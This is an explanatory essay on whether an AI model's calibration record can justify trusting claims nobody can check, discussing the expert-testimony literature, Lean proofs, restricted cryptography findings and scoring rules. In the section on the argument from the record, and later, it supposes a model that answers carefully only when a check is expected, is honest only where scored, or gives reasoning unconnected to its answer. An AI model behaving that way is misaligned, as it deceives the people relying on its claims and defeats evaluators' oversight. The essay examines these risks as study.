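# Can an AI model's calibration record justify believing claims nobody can check?

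## The dissenting scientist and the AI model: what the question is

A calibration record shows how confident an AI model said it was in its answers and how often those answers were right. Testers can build one because they already know the answers to the questions they set. It is harder to say whether a good record also gives people a reason to believe the model's claims when they cannot check them. That question belongs as much to the theory of knowledge as to computer science.

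Suppose a seismologist claims that a fault her whole field regards as inactive will produce a major earthquake within fifty years. Other specialists have read her reasoning and reject it, but none of them can name a test that would settle the matter soon. They can still judge her by her past work, her reputation among her peers and what she stands to lose by being wrong in public. Now suppose an AI model makes the same claim with 90% confidence. It has no career or colleagues, but it has a record of 10,000 scored answers. It stated 90% confidence in 2,000 of them, and about 1,800 of those 2,000 were right. Few scientists, if any, have a scored record that long.

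Most people are in the listener's position most of the time. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from the philosopher John Hardwig's older point that everyone depends on the testimony of experts because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. They argue that demonstrable competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct would justify extending that dependence to AI systems. A calibration record is evidence of competence. They also set aside the dispute about whether a model can hold justified beliefs, and align their approach with the reliabilist view that it is enough for a system's outputs to reliably track the truth. The argument from a calibration record also requires only this reliability.

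### Accuracy, calibration and model versions

A claim is checkable if its audience can establish whether it is true without relying on the claimant, using resources it can spare. A claim is unverifiable if the audience lacks the time, access, money or competence to check it now. Both definitions depend on who the audience is and on the date.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of truth, so a well-calibrated model's 80% claims are true 80% of the time. A model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and states 60% confidence each time is well calibrated but not very accurate, while one that gets 95 right and states 100% each time is accurate but overconfident. Someone facing a claim nobody can check relies mainly on calibration, because the stated confidence is all they have to judge it by.

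People use the word "model" loosely, but a calibration record, strictly speaking, belongs to only one version of a model. A version is one fixed combination of weights (the numbers that training sets), instructions, tools and settings that produces the answers. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. The name Claude, for example, covers different versions used in cryptography research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on encryption methods that the company's researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that a further set of cryptographic results, which Anthropic published on 30 November, came from an internal research version of Claude.

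### Four ways a claim can escape checking

Some claims remain unverified only because nobody has got round to checking them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that its models had produced, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Five weeks later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that nobody had yet run the basic tests on many of these, although nothing prevented it and he had no reason to expect failures. A sign error had already invalidated three of the papers without Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that there will be more mass-produced proofs than people have the attention to check. If they are right, many claims will stay unchecked for years even though any competent person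 could check them.

Other claims take too much computing power or labor to check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of code, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code run, and Anthropic gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Within a week, a claim he had been unable to check came within his reach. Putting a proof into checkable form also takes far less time than it used to. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI generated the much longer Fermat proof in 11 days.

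There are also claims that only a few people can check. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. An outside cryptographer has the training to judge these claims but lacks the details, and so has to take someone else's word for them.

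The available testimony is fairly credible. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid. But Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels and would not name the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat", while on the same day the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption at once. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) found in *The world is not ending* that these mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was. Anthropic, by contrast, published its results of 30 November in full,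 and within a day outside cryptographers had concluded that the attack described there was no practical threat.

The public does not know how much of the restricted work the models did. The companies wrote that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which leaves it unclear who did what. The Associated Press credited the models themselves in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the labs had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The models probably did a great deal of the work. Still, the public has heard a claim from two companies, backed by government agencies, rather than a claim from a model alone at a stated confidence.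 A calibration record would not have helped outsiders much in this case, since they would have had to take an unreleased model's record on trust too.

Finally, a claim may be too hard for any available judge to assess. Imagine that the model supports its earthquake forecast with an argument thousands of steps long, full of approximations that no seismologist can follow or find fault with. More time, money or access would not help. Marchal and colleagues warn that handing research to AI systems could make human peer review of the systems' work obsolete. A calibration record would be most valuable here, because there is no other way to assess the claim. But nobody can later add the claim to the record as a hit or a miss, at least until better judges come along.

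### Why a machine-checked proof is different

Mathematicians have a way around the competence problem for claims that they can state precisely enough. They can use Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs mechanically. The author writes the theorem as code and then writes the proof in the same language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the foundations of mathematics by the rules of logic. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can repeat the check, and the result will be the same whether the author is a celebrated mathematician or an AI model with a dreadful record. Nobody has to rely on the author's record to decide whether to believe the claim.

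A reader does not have to trust the author, but still has to trust that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Buzzard's example on Xena is a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, on which no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as written and Lean would reject any proof of it. A subtler mistake could produce a statement that is true and provable but differs from the author's claim. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The reader also has to check that the author has not added extra axioms or used Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing step. Finally, the reader has to trust Lean itself, in which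 programmers have had to fix at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the code that Lean accepts may not match the written argument. Their example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or build on it, but the theorem still holds as long as its formal statement is right.

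The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority because he has not worked through the proofs himself. He is right about anyone who only reads the announcement. But that reader is relying on public software and whoever has read the formal statement, not on the reputation or record of the proof's author. A doubter with enough time can read the statement and work through the proof instead.

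Some claims, like Lean proofs, come with a way to check them. The attacks that Anthropic published in July included one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that people can be sent the code and watch it recover the keys. Anthropic's faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, is harder to confirm. A Lean proof helps there, but human experts often have to check that the theorem matches the intended claim. A fifty-year earthquake forecast comes with no comparable check.

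### The argument from the record

For a claim like the forecast, someone who wants to rely on the model could reason as follows.

1. The record measures how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
2. The unverifiable claim is relevantly like the scored ones.
3. The system making the claim is the same system that earned the record.
4. That system answers the same way when no check will follow.

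Therefore the claim deserves about the confidence the model states.

In the seismological case, the argument shows only that the listener should be about 90% confident that the fault will rupture. Even if all four premises hold, roughly one in ten claims of this sort will be false, and the listener cannot tell in advance which.

None of the premises includes the experts' rejection of the claim, which may seem odd. Defenders of the argument could reply that the model's 90% already reflects that rejection, since the model has presumably learned what seismologists think. Critics could reply that because a whole field rejects the claim, it is not much like the questions on which the model earned its score. They disagree about the second premise, and much of the case for or against the model depends on it.

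Each premise can fail while the others hold. The record might be a poor measure of the model's calibration even on the claims it covers. Perhaps the answer key contains errors, or the questions and answers were already in the model's training data, so that the testers measured recall. Even a large record can contain too few answers at a given confidence level. If only 20 of the 10,000 answers came with 90% confidence, then 18 correct ones among them would be weak evidence about the next such answer.

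The record might also be sound but cover a different kind of claim. Suppose the 10,000 questions came from textbooks and dealt with earthquakes that have already happened. A forecast about a quiet fault differs from those questions in subject, difficulty and how much anyone knows. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the claims a system was scored on and the claims people now trust it on.

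The system people use may also differ from the one that was tested. A developer might test a model in January and replace its weights in March without renaming it, or testers might score it without internet access while the public uses a version that searches the web. The listener would then be crediting one version with the successes of another. This is much less of a worry with the seismologist, who may change her mind or become less reliable but is still the person who did the earlier work.

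The last premise fails if the model's answers depend on whether a check is likely. Questions with known answers often look different from open ones, and training could have taught the model to respond to them differently. For instance, it could have rewarded careful confidence where graders had an answer key and persuasive writing where they had none. Claims the model gave 90% confidence would then be right nine times in ten on test questions, but at some other rate on open ones. Testers would have trouble noticing, because they can't score the answers that would reveal the failure.

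## What a personal reputation tells a listener, and whether a record can replace it

Philosophers have long asked how an outsider can judge an expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, a novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject where the novice has no reliable opinion, and must decide whom to believe without first becoming an expert. People face this problem when they choose between the seismologist and her critics, or between those critics and an AI model.

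### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, although it seems unclear how novices who know nothing about a field could tell which of an expert's past answers were right.

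His solution is that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone outside there will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows that she has a way of knowing such things that novices lack, even if they never learn what it is.

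A calibration record applies the same idea on a large scale. Testers score the model on many questions whose answers people can now look up. Goldman admits that novices can seldom find out an expert's track record, and that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses, but testers can publish a model's whole record for anyone to read.

Goldman is more cautious about counting heads. Suppose expert X believes a claim *H*, and the novice then learns that expert Y believes it too. By the rules of probability, the novice should multiply the odds of *H* by two ratios, one for each expert:

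P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. A guru and his 10,000 unquestioning followers therefore count as one opinion. The field's rejection of the seismologist's forecast is strong evidence only if her critics reached their conclusions at least partly independently of one another.

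Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) argues that novices cannot use this evidence deeply enough to do what Goldman wants. Levy accepts that people look at credentials, consensus and track records, and that this is appropriate. But to judge whether a consensus is independent enough, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, and only specialists know that. Track records raise a similar problem. A customer whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

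Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such matters to a scientist who judges a field outside her competence, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He thinks people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. Those who trust mainstream universities go on to trust the people those universities appoint, while those who trust a network of cranks extend their trust in the same way and end up with false beliefs. In his view, people who trust the right sources can still gain knowledge from them, but the criteria will not help people who began by trusting the wrong ones.

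A calibration record answers part of this objection. A novice can pick 50 of the 10,000 questions at random, look up the answers and compare them with the published scores, which requires patience but little knowledge of seismology. If one score in ten were wrong, a sample of 50 would miss all the errors only about once in 200 tries. The novice still can't tell whether a forecast about a quiet fault is similar enough to the scored questions for the record to apply, just as the car owner can't tell whether success at fitting brake pads carries over to diagnosing worn ones. The novice has to rely on someone with expertise for that judgment.

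### The parts of a reputation

A scientist's reputation usually rests on a few large results that others have confirmed and that are hard to achieve by luck. Goldman points out that the engineers who planned the moon landing had to choose among indefinitely many possible series of steps, so their success could hardly have been a guess. A calibration record covers many smaller results and is much better evidence of how often a source is right. It includes the failures, which people tend to forget once a scientist is famous, and it shows how confident the source was each time. But thousands of correct textbook answers are only weak evidence that a source can discover something new. AI models have large results too, such as the open problems that OpenAI's models solved, but a list of solved problems is not a calibration record unless it also includes the failed attempts and the model's stated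 confidence on every attempt.

A record is harder to substitute for the judgment of a scientist's peers, who read the reasoning behind a particular claim and look for mistakes in it. The seismologist's critics have done this with her forecast, so their verdict is evidence about that forecast, whereas the model's record is evidence only about a group of earlier claims, and the forecast may not belong with them. A listener who has both kinds of evidence should use both.

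Listeners also care whether a scientist means what she says, and a calibration record is better evidence of this than a reputation, within limits. If a source often made claims up and attached 90% confidence to them, too many of its 90% claims would turn out false. A good score therefore rules out frequent deception on the scored questions, whatever the source's motives, but the source could still be honest only where it expects to be checked.

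A reputation also gives its owner something to lose, and the prospect of public embarrassment can counteract other interests. Those interests can distort what experts conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With an AI model, only the developer has anything to lose. It may lose customers if the model is often wrong in ways they notice, but it also has a commercial interest in the model sounding capable, and a calibration record shows neither incentive.

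The loss is smaller than it looks, however, because the threat of exposure does least to keep people careful when nobody can check what they say. A seismologist who forecasts an earthquake within fifty years may well be dead before anyone can prove her wrong. Until then, she risks only her colleagues' opinion of her, which depends on whether they find the claim plausible.

Colleagues can also ask a scientist for her reasons and see how she handles objections. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence, since a novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that only one side always has an answer. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. This objection applies even more strongly to language models, which can argue fluently for either side of most questions. A calibration record contains no reasons. A model will give some if a user asks,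 but Marchal and colleagues warn that current models' written reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an answer that was already fixed. The user can question that explanation but can't be sure it had anything to do with the answer.

Finally, a reputation belongs to one person, who keeps the credit for old successes and the blame for old mistakes, but a record covers only one model version. A fixed version does have the advantage that its abilities don't change, whereas a scientist's can change a great deal while her name and prizes stay the same.

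### Three reputations that misled

In 1984 Louis de Branges, a mathematician at Purdue University, announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a 1916 conjecture about how large the power series coefficients of certain complex functions can be. He had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, including a 1964 proof about invariant subspaces, and many colleagues were reluctant to work through his book-length manuscript. A seminar in Leningrad worked through it with him and confirmed the proof. He later announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but other mathematicians did not accept them.

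Linus Pauling had the opposite kind of reputation. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and had done fundamental work on the structure of crystals. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an aluminum-manganese alloy whose diffraction pattern had a symmetry that no regularly repeating crystal can have. Such materials are now called quasicrystals. Pauling insisted that Shechtman was seeing twinning, in which ordinary crystals grow together at angles. Many crystallographers shared his doubts at first, but most accepted the finding during the 1980s after seeing better samples. Pauling held to his view until he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

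Michael Atiyah had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, two of the highest honors in mathematics, when he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in September 2018. At 89, he presented a short argument at a meeting in Heidelberg, and mathematicians who read it soon concluded that it did not prove the hypothesis. Specialists had also rejected a proof he released in 2016 about the six-dimensional sphere.

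People remember these cases because reputation misled people, so the cases can't show how often that happens. A mathematician who gave de Branges's proof a 10% chance in early 1984 wasn't necessarily making a mistake, since one in ten claims given that chance should turn out true. In all three cases, reputation affected who examined the claim and how charitably, but other people settled the question by working through the proof or growing better crystals. Nobody can do that for an unverifiable claim, so the listener is left with the first impression.

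A calibration record would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. De Branges's record would have contained a handful of major claims, some of them wrong, and his colleagues would have learned little from it that they didn't already know. For Atiyah, a record limited to recent years would have been a better guide, because it would have included the failure of 2016 and left out the triumphs of the 1960s. Pauling's case is the most troubling for defenders of records. A record of every claim he had made about crystal structures would probably have shown an excellent score, and it would have seemed to cover exactly the right subject. But nearly all the crystals in it would have been ordinary repeating ones, and the dispute was about whether another kind existed.

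### What happens when everyone follows the best record

Suppose listeners ignored reputation and relied on records alone. In *Track Records*, Huang tested a version of this policy in a computer simulation that should have made it easy. A community of simulated scientists tries to work out how biased a coin is. The chance of heads is one of six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each agent tosses the coin once per round and updates its beliefs. The agents differ in how accurately they process evidence, how much weight they give to other agents' opinions, and how much of the community they consult, from only the top 5% to the top half.

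Each agent also forecasts every toss, and all the agents can see one another's complete and correctly scored records. A forecast's score is 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and an agent's track record is its average score so far. An agent that thinks its coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 40% chance of heads forecasts 30%. It scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails.

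Huang compared two versions of this community over 100 rounds, averaging the results over hundreds of runs. In one, the agents ranked each other by track record but based their beliefs only on their own tosses. In the other, they also moved their beliefs toward the average opinion of the agents with the best records. Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate and made an agent's standing a much poorer guide to how accurate that agent was.

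Huang traces this to two causes that work together. After only a few tosses, some agents have good records by luck, and everyone who consults them adopts their mistakes. Opinions then converge, after which records can no longer separate good judges from slightly worse ones. In Huang's example, a coin has a 70% chance of heads, and two agents estimate that chance at 70% and 72%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.0004 per toss. Even if both forecast the same tosses, that gap would reach twice its standard error only after more than 8,000 tosses.

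Making the agents wait until round 51 to consult anyone greatly improved accuracy. Having half of them choose informants at random helped only modestly, and Huang doubts that many real scientists would volunteer to consult people with poor records. She also cautions that it is hard to extrapolate from simplified simulations to real science. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, agents learned whom to consult by slow trial and error, and the community did well. The danger seems to arise when everyone follows a visible leader at once and too early.

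Early luck matters little for an AI model with 10,000 scored answers. But the loss of independent opinion could be worse with a single model than it was among Huang's agents. If every seismologist consults the same model before judging the fault, their agreement with it adds little or no evidence, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers. Listeners would lose peers' judgment as a separate source of evidence, and a record cannot replace that. Marchal and colleagues have a similar worry, that people who rely on AI agents with overlapping training data will come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. If the experts who write the answer keys have also deferred to the model, it will score well partly because the keys repeat its own answers.

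This gives specialists a reason to write down their own judgment before they ask the model, but it doesn't give a lone listener a reason to ignore a good record, since one person's deference does little to reduce the variety of opinion in a field.

### Is reliability enough?

So far the question has been whether a source is usually right. Some philosophers hold that this is the main thing a listener needs to know, while others say it can't be enough, however good the record.

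Durán and Formanek (2018) set out the first view, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust*. They applied it to computer simulations whose workings people cannot follow. It builds on Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán later extended it to algorithms in general, as an alternative to the idea that users must see how an algorithm works to be justified in believing its results. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state the principle in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*: a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. "Reliable" means that it usually gives adequate results in the kinds of cases people use it for.

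These philosophers ask for more than a record. Ferrario and colleagues treat past performance as one of three kinds of evidence for reliability. The second is whether the system meets the standards of its field, which include testing under the intended conditions of use and honest treatment of uncertainty. The third concerns the institutions around the system, including who monitors it, who audits it, and who tells users when an update has changed it. No single indicator is enough in every setting. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that users cannot responsibly just assume a system's results are correct when errors could have serious moral and legal consequences. They have to justify their reliance on the system, and a calibration record is an obvious place to start.

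In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires a kind of understanding and intellectual ability that these systems lack. They allow that a person who successfully uses an AI system can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert.

The best reply is that the argument from the record doesn't assume the model is an expert. People are right to believe a thermometer's readings even though it understands nothing about heat. But they use thermometers within a range where others have tested them, and physicists can explain why they work there. Understanding matters because it gives a reason to expect success on questions unlike the old ones, and Goldman counts the ability to answer new questions as part of expertise. The objection is therefore a doubt about whether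 the model will succeed on unfamiliar questions, which testers can investigate by giving it some. The hybrid helps least with claims that no human can assess, because its human half has little to contribute.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald would let AI systems count as authorities. As Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recounts, Hauswald starts from the fact that people already defer to some sources that have no beliefs or give no testimony, and revises the concept of an epistemic authority to make room for AI. Hauswald also points out that the novice's problem returns when two AI systems disagree. Bell objects that revising the concept does not do much to settle when people should rely on an AI system. He would rather reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, while keeping track of where the comparison breaks down. Bell has a point, since calling the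 model an authority would not make its earthquake forecast any more or less likely to be true. (Philosophers also disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace a listener's own judgment or only add to it.)

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two reasons for refusing large language models this status. One is that they are bullshit machines. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Hauswald, replying in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks in the article's title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. Indifference to the truth is a reason to expect errors, but a long record can show whether they occurred. If training rewards correct answers, a model's outputs could track the truth even though nothing in the model cares about it. Mizrahi's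 worry is stronger for claims that nobody will score. People who care about the truth have a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking, but it is less clear why a model's reliability should extend beyond the kinds of questions on which training rewarded it.

Mizrahi's other reason is that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or answer for what they say. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related problem for science as a whole. Philosophers largely agree that scientists who depend on one another's work need to trust their colleagues, not merely rely on them, and that such trust is possible only between people who can hold each other to account. An opaque AI system in the middle of a research project breaks this chain of trust between scientists.

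Accountability gives people a reason to take care, and it gives those harmed by a mistake someone to blame. A defender of records can reply that a record measures the results of care directly, whatever produced them, and that the companies that build AI systems and the officials who act on their outputs can take the blame. If a mayor evacuates a town because a model is 90% confident of an earthquake, the mayor has to answer for the decision. This reply works fairly well when the question is what to believe, because a forecast is no less likely to be true when there is nobody to blame for it. It works less well for Koskinen's scientists, who need colleagues to stand behind results that the rest of the team cannot examine.

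Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize its limits in a particular case. They want AI systems to make those limits clear, to let users inspect and contest each output, and to respect what users themselves know. A model that states 90% confidence in one claim and 55% in another already gives some indication of its limits. But if nobody is competent to inspect a claim, requiring that users be able to inspect it would rule out relying on it. That may be right in medicine and law, where a mistake can harm a patient or a client, but it seems too strict for someone who only wants to know how likely the claim is to be true.

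Marchal and colleagues want competence, intellectually virtuous behavior and falsifiability from an AI system. A record measures competence. It is also some evidence of virtue, since they judge virtue by how a system behaves and count honesty about uncertainty as part of it. Falsifiability requires the model to set out its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting findings and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, none of which a record contains. Where AI systems come to know more than people do, Marchal and colleagues expect evaluators to judge the plausibility, testability and consistency of the reasoning rather than the answers.

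Even when the model's reasoning is too long or too difficult for anyone to follow, people can often check some consequences of a claim they can't check directly. If the model has good grounds for expecting the quiet fault to rupture within fifty years, those grounds probably imply something about how fast the land on either side is moving now, and geologists could measure that by satellite within a few years. If the land isn't moving as the model predicted, listeners would have evidence against this particular forecast, which they could never get from the model's scores on other questions.

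## What a calibration record measures

The argument from the record assumes that the record measures how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Whether it does depends partly on how testers score stated confidence, because different scores reward different things. It also depends on how many questions they ask and whether the questions and answers are sound.

### Calibration and calibration error

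Take a record of *N* claims. For claim number *t*, let *pₜ* be the confidence the model stated, and let *yₜ* be 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The model is perfectly calibrated on this record if, for every confidence level *p* it used,

(number of true claims stated at *p*) ÷ (number of claims stated at *p*) = *p*

A single claim can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains, she may still have been right about the chance. Over many claims, poor calibration can be easy to see. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes figures from psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of ten-year forecasts pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% happened. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but only 12% happened.

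A reliability diagram shows such gaps by plotting stated confidence along the bottom and the share of true claims up the side, with one point for each confidence level. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Tetlock's optimists would have a point far below the diagonal, at 65% confidence and 15% true.

Testers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

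ECE = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*) × |average confidence in bin *k* − share of true claims in bin *k*|

Here *nₖ* is the number of claims in bin *k*. The choice of bins can greatly change the result. Suppose a model states 45% confidence in 100 claims, 65 of which are true, and 55% in another 100, 35 of which are true. It is off by 20 points at both levels. But if a single bin runs from 40% to 60%, the average confidence and the share of true claims in it are both 50%, so the error is zero. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports an error of 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten for the same set of answers. A published calibration error is therefore hard to interpret unless the bins, and preferably the answers, are published with it.

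### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

*B* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*pₜ* − *yₜ*)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. If a claim has a chance *q* of being true and the model states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so the expected score is lowest when the model states *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

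The Brier score mixes two abilities, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of his formula:

*B* = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, group the claims by stated confidence. Let *Pₖ* be the confidence at level *k*, *nₖ* the number of claims stated at that level, *fₖ* the share of them that were true, and *f* the share of all claims that were true, which is also known as the base rate. Then

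reliability = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*) × (*fₖ* − *Pₖ*)²

resolution = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*) × (*fₖ* − *f*)²

uncertainty = *f*(1 − *f*)

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration, so a lower figure is better. Resolution measures how well the model separates claims that are likely to be true from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

Suppose three models are scored on the same 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true. The first model gives every claim a 70% probability of being true. The second gives 95% to 500 claims, of which 475 are true, and 45% to the other 500, of which 225 are true. The third sorts the claims into the same two groups but gives them 99% and 65%.

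| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1475 |
| 99% or 65% | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1683 |

The first two models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide which claims to believe. The third is overconfident but still beats the first. Anyone with its record can also correct its overconfidence by reading 99% as 95% and 65% as 45%. This kind of correction can't improve the first model, because it gives every claim the same number. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule in forecast verification that statistical correction can fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

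The repair also works while the record is still growing. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster can remove the whole penalty for poor calibration in the long run by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when it gave that probability before. This holds even if the pattern of outcomes keeps changing. Such corrections don't necessarily help a language model separate doubtful claims from safe ones. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026), rescaling the confidence of a small, older Llama model cut its calibration error on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013, but its score for ranking claims from doubtful to safe stayed at 0.523.

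The argument from the record can therefore work even if the model is poorly calibrated. If claims stated at 90% have been true 80% of the time, the listener can give the next such claim a probability of 80%, provided the other premises hold. She still needs a model with good resolution, and she needs the record to correct the model's stated confidence.

Good calibration still has practical value because people can use the stated numbers directly. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper score. So someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability would not, over the long run, have done better by treating 70% as some other number. This holds whatever she has at stake, as long as her gains and losses are bounded.

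### Calibration without knowledge

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated because it has the base rate right. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster announces a chance of rain each day and an opponent chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make the forecasts badly calibrated by choosing rain whenever the stated chance is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

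Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster who randomizes can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose first that she knows Nature's strategy, including any probabilities it uses. She can announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%, and over enough days how often it rains will roughly match her forecasts. Every strategy of Nature's therefore has a well-calibrated reply. Because the number of days and the list of allowed forecasts are both finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. By that theorem, if the forecaster has a good enough reply to each of Nature's randomized strategies, she also has a single randomized strategy that is good enough against all of them.

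Hart also shows that after *N*³ days the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough to keep the expected error within 10 percentage points and a million days to keep it within one. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that its result couldn't be true.

Passing a calibration test is not enough, on its own, to show that a forecaster knows the subject, and better tests of the same general kind don't solve this problem. Foster and Vohra's 2011 review describes a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such test, there is a method that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use to pass it too.

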